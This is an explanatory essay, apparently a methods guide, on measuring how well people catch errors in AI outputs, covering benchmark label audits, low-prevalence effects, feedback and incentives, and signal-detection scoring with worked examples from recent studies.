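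- AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and inspect the program's files. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and escalated disagreements. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same detailed review, so the true share could be higher. But auditors apply different standards, and a separate audit of the whole set, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

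OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds, which would affect a mixed set differently. Overly strict tests reject programs that work, so correct outputs are labeled wrong. Prompts that omit a tested requirement, or mislead about it, can have the same effect. Tests with low coverage let incomplete programs pass, so wrong outputs are labeled correct. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review did so for 4.1%. The engineers' figure is close to the tenth in the example above, but a program that passes a weak test may still be correct.

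Both benchmarks are unusually hard to label, and most testers will use simpler material. A set of astronomy facts checked against a textbook should have far fewer bad labels, but testers can't know this without also checking the items labeled correct.

### Adjudicating without the tested AI

The AI system that wrote the outputs shouldn't label them, because it may repeat its mistakes when checking. Using a group of other models instead helps only partly, because models often make the same mistakes. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged questions in cybersecurity benchmarks where at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the answer key. A further automated check of about 1,000 flagged questions found that the key was right in 65.4% of cases and wrong in 23.8%, with most of the rest uncertain. Replacing the key with the majority answer on these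 questions would therefore have made the labels worse.

Models are more useful for finding items for people to check. Land and Bikel's statistical indicator, based on how models answer across many questions, worked much better than a majority vote. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of those it did not flag.

At least two people should assign the final labels independently. They should see the task, the output and the reference material, but not each other's labels, the AI's defence of its answer or any note about a planted error. OpenAI's engineers followed part of this procedure by forming their own judgment from the task, tests and reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. Labellers should also give evidence for each label. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, asks anyone who reports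 a mistake to name the page that settles it.

Testers should then report how well the labellers agreed. Raw agreement can be misleading when most outputs are correct. Imagine that two labellers each mark 5 of 100 outputs as wrong but never choose the same one. They agree on 90% of the outputs without agreeing on a single error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

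Chance agreement here is 90.5% (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so kappa is slightly below zero. If the labellers had instead each marked 30 outputs as wrong and agreed on 25, raw agreement would again be 90%, but chance agreement would be 58% and kappa about 0.76. A kappa from a small sample also needs a confidence interval. Labellers who share a misconception can still have a high kappa, which is another reason to ask for evidence.

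Before the test, testers should write down how they will settle disagreements and when they will exclude an item. For example, when two experts disagree, a third could decide, and testers could exclude the item from the main score if the third expert can't find decisive evidence either. Otherwise, they could drop items that go against their preferred result, perhaps without realising it.

Participants' answers can still reveal a bad label. If many of the best judges flag a "correct" output, its label is worth rechecking. But if testers recheck only the labels that participants disagreed with, their corrections can only raise people's scores. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* has a similar limitation. Its corrections came from questions that one system had answered confidently but wrongly according to the key, so the overall error rate is still unknown. About 95 other disagreements are documented but left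 unchanged because nobody could prove the key wrong.

Rechecking a random sample of the items labeled correct avoids this bias. If an expert rechecks 30 of them and finds no errors, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the items labeled correct are wrong. Lowering that limit to 2% requires rechecking about 150 items and finding no errors. In a small set, rechecking every item makes more sense.

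Finally, testers can score the same responses under several labelling rules. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) shows how much the rule can matter. It used three AI models as arbitrators to look for errors in human judgments of which of two chatbot answers was better. One arbitrator alone confirmed 191 errors, at least two of the three agreed on 118, and all three agreed on only 38. In a mixed set, testers could compute each score three ways, with disputed items counted as wrong, counted as correct, and left out. If one group of participants does better than another under only one of these rules, the evidence for a difference is weak.

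They can do this only if they have kept every original verdict. Even then, new labels can't repair a badly worded item. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch found faults in two problems in January 2026. It could regrade the saved answers to the problem with a faulty grading program, but it had to run the models again on the one with a faulty problem statement. If the participants were people, testers would have to drop the badly worded item or find new participants.

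### A study of AI-generated dataset entries

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used source texts as ground truth in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, their study of different kinds of help for people checking AI-generated answers. They took three popular science articles about threatened animals and had a language model extract five details from each, such as the location of the study, the threats to the animal and the main finding. One researcher judged all 15 answers accurate, so the team prompted the same model for plausible wrong answers. A researcher then checked these and edited them to match the correct answers in format and detail.

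Each of the 162 participants, recruited online in the United States, judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. A third of the participants could open the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked as most relevant to the answer. The rest saw a language model's explanation of whether the article supported the answer.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
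|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Hit rate (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| False-alarm rate (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The two calculated rows follow from the rows above them and the 30% error share. People with the explanation caught only about half as many errors as the others but accepted nearly all the correct answers, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The calculated rates give a d′ between 1.8 and 2.0 in every group, so the explanations seem to have mainly changed how readily people flagged an answer. These d′ values are rough estimates because they are based on group averages.

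The design probably made the explanations more persuasive than they needed to be. Participants read that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but the explanations came from the same model that had written the answers. The researchers prompted it to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Sometimes it explained why an answer was wrong instead, and they kept those explanations. Irons and colleagues suggest that a tool presenting the case for and against each answer might do less harm.

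The kind of help made no significant difference to accuracy on short answers, such as a location. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the AI explanation. People with the three paragraphs tended to reject too many of these longer answers, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm them. The researchers excluded responses where participants had apparently not used the material provided, so the results describe people who at least opened it.

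Some of the wrong answers were partly right. One article's main finding was that feeding predators reduced their raids on the nests of the capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%, and increased the number of chicks per hen by 130%. The wrong version also described a benefit from feeding, but gave a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. A participant who checked only the gist could reasonably have accepted it.

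The study's labels depended heavily on one researcher's judgment. There is no sign that any were wrong, but one bad label would have mattered in a set this small. If one of the 15 correct answers had contained an error, and people with the full article had caught it as often as they caught the other errors, it would have accounted for about half of that group's false alarms.

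## Choosing the share and order of wrong outputs

Testers get the most precise measurement per person when half the outputs they show are wrong. But most AI systems in use make errors less often than that, and people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Someone who catches 80% of the errors in a half-wrong set may therefore catch a much smaller share at work.

To see how much precision could be lost, suppose a person would flag 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones in the long run, and she judges 40 outputs.

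| Error share | Wrong outputs she sees | Standard error of her hit rate | Standard error of her false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 11 points | 7 points |
| 20% | 8 | 17 points | 5 points |
| 5% | 2 | 35 points | 5 points |

With only two wrong outputs, her hit rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. To show her 20 wrong outputs at an error share of 5%, the tester would need 400 outputs, which would take nearly seven hours at one minute each. Many testers compromise; Pak and colleagues, for instance, used an error share of about 30%, as did Irons and colleagues.

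### How people miss rare targets

Most of the evidence on rare targets comes from visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, and people's miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. The effect can be larger. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most one display in ten contains one.

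*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* found that even expert radiologists missed more cancers during normal clinic work, where about 1% of cases were cancers, than in a laboratory set with many cancers.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), meaning they needed much more evidence before reporting a target. Their sensitivity did not reliably change. The average shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies found larger shifts, which can happen when unimpressive results go unpublished. The data also covered fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying effects.

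If the same is true of AI outputs, a set in which half the outputs are wrong gives a fairly good measure of how well a person tells wrong outputs from correct ones, but overstates how readily she would flag outputs in ordinary use. For example, she might flag 80% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the correct ones in such a set. If only her criterion were higher in ordinary use, these rates could fall to 52% and 5%, with her d′ still at about 1.7.

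Missing most of the wrong outputs wouldn't necessarily make her careless. If 5% of the outputs are wrong and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, a person with this d′ makes the fewest mistakes by flagging only 18% of the wrong outputs and almost none of the correct ones. Even then, she is right about 95.5% of the time, compared with 95% for someone who accepts everything. Her high miss rate is a problem only if missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm, which it usually is in medicine or law.

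People may also miss rare targets because they stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to wandering attention. If so, breaks and shorter sessions might help more than warnings to be suspicious.

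### From images to AI answers

Someone checking a chatbot's answer can see every claim in it but has difficulty knowing whether each one is true. This is more like sorting items into categories than searching a picture, and in sorting tasks, rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which one category became rarer. People started putting borderline cases into that category when they received no feedback, but became more reluctant to use it when they did. By analogy, as real errors become rare, a reader who never learns which answers were wrong might start flagging harmless wording.

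But people can also miss rare items in a sorting task without feedback. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. The experimenters gave feedback only during practice, but before each block they announced what share of the cells would be cancerous. When the share was 10%, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. The majority verdict of seven students missed slightly more, because a majority vote only helps if individuals are right more often than not. Announcing the share may have had the same effect that feedback has in other experiments.

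Direct evidence about AI outputs is harder to find. Anthis and colleagues varied the error share of their diagram-making system, but they measured how much people used it, not whether they noticed its errors. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a proposal to limit the volume of AI-assisted submissions to patent offices, courts and journals, Naito (2026) assumes that reviewers check less and miss disproportionately many errors when errors are rare. The assumption comes from earlier research, and Naito doesn't test it. It is plausible, but the experiments without feedback are a reason to test it before relying on it.

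### The false-trust study

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately used a set in which half the answers were wrong. They wanted to know which kinds of explanation help people judge an AI's answer when they can't check it themselves, and they argued that with a nearly perfect AI, even people who trusted every answer would do well.

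The problems came from JEE-Bench, a collection of difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, wrote the answers, so the errors were natural ones. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problems. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

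- The answer alone.
- The answer with R1's full reasoning trace, the text it generated while working towards the answer.
- The answer with a summary of that trace by another model.
- The answer with a one-sided explanation, in which a model argued that the answer was correct.
- The answer with a two-sided explanation, in which a model gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be wrong.

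Each person judged eight answers, four correct and four wrong. Four problems were the same for everybody, so the researchers could compare the conditions on the same material. The other four, two with correct answers and two with wrong ones, were a random sample for each person, so that the results wouldn't depend entirely on a few hand-picked problems. The fixed problems still strongly influence the results, since each fixed wrong answer accounts for a quarter of all judgments of wrong answers.

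For each problem, participants first said whether they could solve it, and those who said yes had to give their answer. Then they saw the AI's answer, judged whether it was correct, and rated their confidence and trust. They earned $3 for taking part and 25 cents for each correct judgment, up to $5 in total.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are wrong | The same if 5% of answers were wrong (calculated) |
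|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 4.5% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 3.7% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 3.9% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 4.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 3.5% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This measure matters to someone who receives only the accepted answers. It differs from the miss rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people accept.

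The researchers also report precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that people accept). When half the answers are wrong, these two figures give the miss rate:

miss rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

People accepted about 53% of the wrong answers when they saw the answer alone (60.9% × 46.7 / 53.3) and about 58% when they read a one-sided explanation (75.0% × 43.8 / 56.2). The miss rates in the table differ slightly, probably because the researchers counted slightly different sets of judgments. False trust still fell from 47% to 44% with the one-sided explanation, because people also accepted many more correct answers, which made the wrong ones a smaller share of what they accepted.

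Some of the study's conclusions don't match its figures. Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but by their own definition of false trust, every kind of explanation reduced it. They also write that people accepted more of the correct answers and rejected more of the wrong ones only with the two-sided explanation, but people did both with the summary too, by smaller margins.

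The two-sided explanation does not stand out in sensitivity either. The acceptance rates give a d′ of about 0.54 for the two-sided explanation, 0.57 for the full trace and 0.16 for the answer alone. People judged 60.4% of answers correctly with either the two-sided explanation or the full trace. The main difference was that people with the trace accepted more answers, both correct and wrong.

These differences are also small for a study of this size. The main text has no significance tests, but the percentages allow a rough check, based on about 100 judgments of wrong answers and 100 of correct ones in each condition:

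- The one-sided explanation raised the miss rate by about 4 points compared with the answer alone, with a 95% confidence interval from −10 to +18 points.
- The two-sided explanation lowered it by 7 points, with an interval from a 21-point fall to a 7-point rise.
- The largest difference in miss rates, 11 points between one-sided and two-sided explanations, has a p-value of about 0.12.

The clearest results are for the correct answers, which people accepted 60% of the time when they saw the answer alone, 74% with a one-sided explanation and 75% with the full trace. The p-values for these increases are about 0.04 and 0.03, but the test treats every judgment as independent, even though each person made several. There are also eight such comparisons with the answer alone, so one or two p-values just below 0.05 aren't strong evidence. The researchers would have needed about 600 people per condition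 to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point change in the miss rate.

People's helpfulness ratings also suggest how they decided. They found the one-sided explanation helpful in 83% of cases and the full trace helpful in only 56.5%. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly. A confusing trace may have been a useful warning, since the AI was wrong in most of those cases.

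### The same readers with fewer wrong answers

The last column of the table shows how strongly false trust depends on the error share. Take the rates for the full reasoning trace and suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. People would accept 54% of the wrong answers, which is 27, and 75% of the 950 correct ones, which is about 713. False trust would be:

27 / (27 + 713) ≈ 3.7%

It was 42% in the experiment. People would be no better at spotting errors and would still accept more than half of the wrong answers, but there would be fewer wrong answers to accept.

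False trust is easier to interpret when compared with the error share, which is the false trust a person would have by accepting everything. In the experiment, reading the traces reduced the share of wrong answers among accepted answers from 50% to 42%. At an error share of 5%, it would reduce that share from 5% to 3.7%. The miss rates in the five conditions would still range from 47% to 58%, but false trust would differ by only one percentage point, which could easily make the explanation seem unimportant. Studies that report false trust should therefore report the error share next to it, and readers should not compare false trust between studies with different error shares.

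People might not keep to these rates if errors were rarer. At the rates for the full trace, they would flag about 261 of the 1,000 answers, and 238 of those flags (91%) would be false alarms. People who learned how often their flags were wrong would probably flag fewer answers, and the miss rate would then rise above 54%. False trust would still look low, because even accepting every answer gives only 5%.

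A set with a third to a half of its outputs wrong makes sense for comparing people or kinds of explanation. Testers should also try a realistic share if they want to predict how many errors people will miss in use. They could give two groups 100 outputs each, including the same ten wrong and ten correct ones. The other 80 would be half wrong for one group and all correct for the other, giving error shares of 50% and 10%. If the 10% group catches fewer of the shared errors, the cause is the error share, because both groups judged the same errors in a test of the same length. False alarms on the shared correct outputs would help show whether the criterion moved or people became less able to tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

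### A run of correct outputs first

Two sets with the same share of errors can lead people to expect different things if the errors come in a different order. In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

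| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the first ten cases served to establish the system's credibility. A system that is wrong 5% of the time has a 60% chance of getting ten cases in a row right, but one that is wrong 30% of the time, as this system was in the next 40 cases, has only a 3% chance. The first ten cases therefore gave the radiologists reason to think the system was much better than it was.

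The study can't show how much this mattered, because everyone saw the same ten correct suggestions first. A comparison group with the wrong suggestions spread over all 50 cases would have shown it. The researchers also acknowledged that they had no comparison with radiologists working without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been hard to rate anyway, so the suggestions may not account for the whole drop from about 80% to 20%. Sánchez adds that the share of errors was far higher than in systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The study is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but weak evidence of how often that happens.

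Unless they are studying order, testers should shuffle the outputs separately for each participant and record each output's position to check whether people flag fewer outputs as the test goes on. Shuffling also evens out the effects of an early error, which can lower trust for a while. To imitate a user who has come to rely on a system, testers can start half the participants with a run of correct outputs and shuffle the same outputs for the rest.

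Order within a single item can matter too. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested a computer aid that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. People missed fewer cancers, with no more false alarms, when they searched the image before seeing the marks than when the marks were there from the start. A tester could similarly ask people for their own answer before showing the chatbot's, but the result would then apply to people who work out their own answer first, which most chatbot users may not do.

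### Feedback, pay and time limits

Telling people after each item whether they were right also teaches them how rare the targets are. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, the criterion shift was almost one standard deviation larger with feedback after every trial than with no feedback (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.9). Summaries after each block of trials had no reliable effect, though all the estimates for them came from a single publication.

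Epping and colleagues used this in a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images people saw had known answers, and people got feedback only on those. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the feedback images for some groups and 50% for others. In every group, they appeared in 20% of the other images.

With 20%, people missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells among the other images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy ones. With 50%, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together, although the images they were judging were no different. Practice items can therefore set people's expectations for the whole test, so testers should give the practice items the error share they want people to expect. It is usually better to give no feedback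 during the test.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. The only one that reduced misses was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

Pay can encourage people to read carefully, but the right scheme depends on the share of wrong outputs. In Palod and colleagues' study, someone who accepted every answer would have earned half the bonus. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong, that person would have earned 95% of it, more than the roughly 74% earned by someone who judged answers at the rates measured for the full trace, so the scheme would have rewarded people for not reading. At that error share, testers could instead pay 19 times as much for flagging a wrong output as for accepting a correct one, so that accepting everything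 earns no more than rejecting everything.

Higher rewards for rare targets seem to help people find them. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. So higher rewards probably won't make people treat a 5% error share as if it were 50%.

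Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of time limits on the criterion shift, but they caution that tasks with strict limits often differ in other ways, such as having fewer objects to search. People on DiagnosUs had no time limit and still missed more than a third of the cancerous cells when the feedback images contained the true share of cancerous cells. A generous limit therefore does not protect against the effect. With written answers, testers should base the limit on how long each error takes to verify.

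### What to tell participants about errors

Testers have to say something about the AI's accuracy, and the wording can change the result. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, readers detected cancers better when the instructions stressed that the computer aid could be wrong. Asking people to find mistakes may have a similar effect, because it implies that there are some.

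One option is a general warning that the AI can make mistakes, like the ones chatbot companies print under the text box. This is probably best for predicting how people behave in ordinary use. Another is to state the error share, as the experimenters did with the students who classified blood cells. Everyone then starts with the same expectation, which makes differences between people easier to interpret. But testers should give it as an approximate figure for the system. If people know that exactly four of eight answers are wrong, those who have already flagged four can accept the rest without reading them.

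Telling people a false share of wrong outputs would let testers separate the effect of what people expect from the effect of what they see, but it requires deceiving them and explaining the deception afterwards. It may also stop working once people notice that the outputs don't match the stated share.

Whatever instructions participants received, testers can ask them at the end what share of the outputs they thought was wrong. If 10% were wrong and the average guess is 40%, participants were expecting far more errors than there were, perhaps because they knew it was a test. They probably flagged more outputs than they would have at work.

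## Scoring error detection

A person's hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that she flags, and her false-alarm rate is the share of correct ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception (did a tone sound or not?), turns these two rates into her sensitivity, d′, and her criterion, c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

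The function z converts a percentage into the point on the bell curve below which that percentage of the curve lies, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Spreadsheets have it built in (NORMSINV in Excel).

The formulas come from a model in which every output gives the reader some amount of doubt. The amounts form one bell curve for correct outputs and another for wrong ones. Wrong outputs give her more doubt on average, but the curves overlap. Her d′ is the distance between the centers of the two curves. Her criterion is the amount of doubt at which she starts flagging outputs, measured from the point halfway between the centers.

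A d′ of 0 means a reader can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones. If she has no bias toward or against flagging (c = 0), a d′ of 1 means she catches 69% of the errors and wrongly flags 31% of the correct outputs. With a d′ of 2, the figures are 84% and 16%. The reader of the ten astronomy answers, who caught two errors out of four and flagged one correct answer out of six, has a d′ of 0.97 and a c of 0.48, so she was somewhat reluctant to flag.

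### Same accuracy, different readers

Suppose two people each judge 50 wrong and 50 correct outputs.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 26 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 1 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| d′ | 2.10 | 1.37 |
| c | 1.00 | −0.16 |

Ben catches many more errors, but Anna is better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. She flags an output only when she is nearly certain, so she needs encouragement to voice her doubts. If she relaxed her criterion to 0, she would catch about 85% of the errors and wrongly flag 15% of the correct outputs, and her accuracy would rise to 85%. Ben is already close to the best accuracy he can get with his d′, so to improve he needs to learn more about the subject or look things up.

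*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example of this distinction from radiology. In 1949, the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This turned out to be partly because they used different criteria. Radiologists were then instructed to go through all the images with a low criterion first and re-examine the suspicious ones with a high criterion.

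Accuracy can also fall when d′ does not. In the restaurant audits by Chen and colleagues, the five language models judged 80% of the recommendations correctly when they saw no account of how the recommending model had checked its work, and 70% when they saw a detailed one. With the detailed account, the models flagged errors more readily: false alarms rose from 39% to 60%, and c fell from −0.94 to −1.59. They were no worse at telling good recommendations from bad, with a d′ of 2.42 without the account and 2.66 with it.

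Chen and colleagues calculate that the extra suspicion would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. That might be true for drug doses but is very unlikely for restaurants.

With human judges, d′ and plain accuracy often lead to much the same conclusions. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalyses 14 lie-detection experiments, with 2,349 respondents and 32,776 judgments, and finds that percentage correct and sensitivity correlate almost perfectly. I would still report both rates and both scores, since doing so takes no extra work and a reader can't recover them from accuracy alone.

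### Graded answers and the ROC curve

A tester learns more from each item by asking for a rating instead of a yes or no. For example, a person could rate 20 wrong and 20 correct outputs on a four-point scale.

| Rating | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Surely wrong | 6 | 1 |
| Probably wrong | 6 | 3 |
| Probably correct | 5 | 6 |
| Surely correct | 3 | 10 |

The tester can decide afterwards which ratings count as flags. If only "surely wrong" counts, the hit rate is 30% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. If "probably wrong" also counts, the rates are 60% and 20%. If everything except "surely correct" counts, they are 85% and 50%. The criterion moves from 1.1 to 0.3 to −0.5, but d′ stays between 1.0 and 1.1.

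The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. The area under it measures sensitivity without depending on any one cut-off. This area is the chance that she rated a randomly chosen wrong output as more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for someone guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. In this example, joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.76. A smooth curve gives slightly more because it lies above the straight lines between points.

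When people have only answered yes or no, a tester can estimate the area under the ROC curve from d′. The estimate is the share of the standard normal curve that lies below d′/√2, which is 0.78 for a d′ of 1.1.

Ratings, unlike yes-or-no answers, also let the tester check whether doubt varies equally for correct and wrong outputs. d′ is independent of the criterion only if it does and if doubt follows a bell curve for both. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the assumption of equal spread as particularly suspect. If d′ drifts steadily from one cut-off to the next, that is a sign that the spreads differ, and the area under a curve fitted to the ratings is then the better measure.

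Scoring also needs a rule for "not sure" answers. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), people judged whether their teammates were humans or AI systems, and the researchers excluded "not sure" answers when calculating d′. If people choose "not sure" mostly for the hardest items, excluding those answers makes everyone seem better at telling the items apart than they are. Treating "not sure" as the middle of the rating scale avoids this.

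Another option is to show people a correct and a wrong version side by side and ask which is wrong. The percentage correct then estimates the ROC area directly, because the choice doesn't depend on a person's threshold for flagging an answer. But people checking AI outputs at work don't have the correct version for comparison, and this test doesn't measure how readily they flag answers.

### Rates of zero and one

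Somebody who catches every error has a hit rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of wrong and correct outputs, before calculating the rates. Its advocates recommend doing this for everyone, including people whose rates aren't extreme. It lowers the astronomy reader's d′ from 0.97 to 0.79.

With this correction, the highest possible d′ depends on the length of the test. A perfect score on the ten astronomy answers gives a d′ of 2.7, and a perfect score on 20 wrong and 20 correct outputs gives 4.0. Testers therefore shouldn't compare the d′ of people with near-perfect scores on tests of different lengths.

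The d′ values of the five language models have this weakness. The published rates work out to about four misses among 285 wrong recommendations when the models saw no account of the checking, and none when they saw the detailed account. A single miss with the detailed account would have lowered d′ there from 2.7 to 2.3. The rise in false alarms is well supported, but the claim that sensitivity held steady depends on a handful of misses, and harder errors would have tested it better.

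### Experts and the scores of an AI judge

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) illustrates these measures with a test of whether experts would notice planted errors in an AI judge's scores. The researchers built the judge to watch a teaching video and score it from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, visual design and pacing. It scores each video for a particular learner, such as a seventh-grader who can concentrate for 15 minutes.

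The 12 experts came from universities in Taiwan and had at least an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience. They first watched 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science and scored each on ten qualities without seeing the AI's scores. In a second round they saw the AI's score and its reasons, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score. In the instructions, the researchers warned them that the assistant could be wrong but didn't mention having altered some of the scores.

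The researchers altered 34 of the 120 scores, at most three per video, by at least two points each. They excluded eight of these because the experts' consensus was unclear or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Of the remaining 26 altered scores, nine were too favourable and 17 too critical. For comparison, the researchers used the 80 unaltered scores that were within one point of the ground truth and left out the six that were further off.

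An agreement rating of 1 or 2 counted as a flag. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors (312 ratings) and 10% of the correct scores (960 ratings). They flagged 51% of the excessive praise and 40% of the excessive criticism. The area under the ROC curve was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 0.80.

The pooled rates give a d′ of about 1.1:

d′ = z(44%) − z(10%) = −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13

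c = −½ (−0.15 − 1.28) = 0.72

The experts could tell wrong scores from correct ones, but their impressions of the two overlapped a lot, and they were reluctant to flag scores as wrong. With the same d′ and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 71% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 29% of the correct scores. Their reluctance wasn't unreasonable, because about a quarter of the scores in this comparison were wrong, and at that rate a criterion (c) of about 1.0 would have led to the fewest mistakes if misses and false alarms are equally bad.

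The value of c also depends on the researchers' cut-off. They counted a rating of 3 as acceptance, although an expert who chose it may well have had doubts. The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on the cut-off, and it is close to the 0.79 that a d′ of 1.13 predicts.

Bigger errors were easier to catch.

| Size of the planted error | Caught | d′ (calculated, with 10% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
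| 2 points | 29% | 0.7 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.1 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.4 |

Sensitivity (d′) rises by about 0.35 for each point of error. This matches the simple mathematical model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), where the false-alarm rate is fixed and sensitivity grows in proportion to the size of the error. With only three catch rates from 26 errors, the close fit could be luck. The experts missed even four-point errors, the largest possible on this scale, almost half the time.

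The ground truth is the weakest part of the study. One researcher set it after looking at the experts' first scores, their discussion and the AI's comments. Dong and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with four other rules for setting the ground truth, based only on the experts' first scores (mean, median, most common score, and mean without the highest and lowest). The area was 0.77 or 0.78 with all four.

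This is reassuring about the researcher's judgment, but the other rules have a separate problem. The people taking the test had also supplied the ground truth, so a "wrong" score was partly one that differed from what they had already said. They also agreed only moderately with one another at first (Krippendorff's α of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they could all make the same mistake. All 12 experts had accepted one biology video's explanation as essentially correct, but it placed the copying of DNA in the first phase of meiosis, when it happens before meiosis begins. The AI noticed this error.

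Leaving out the unclear cases probably made the experts look better too, since the remaining scores were all either clearly right or clearly wrong.

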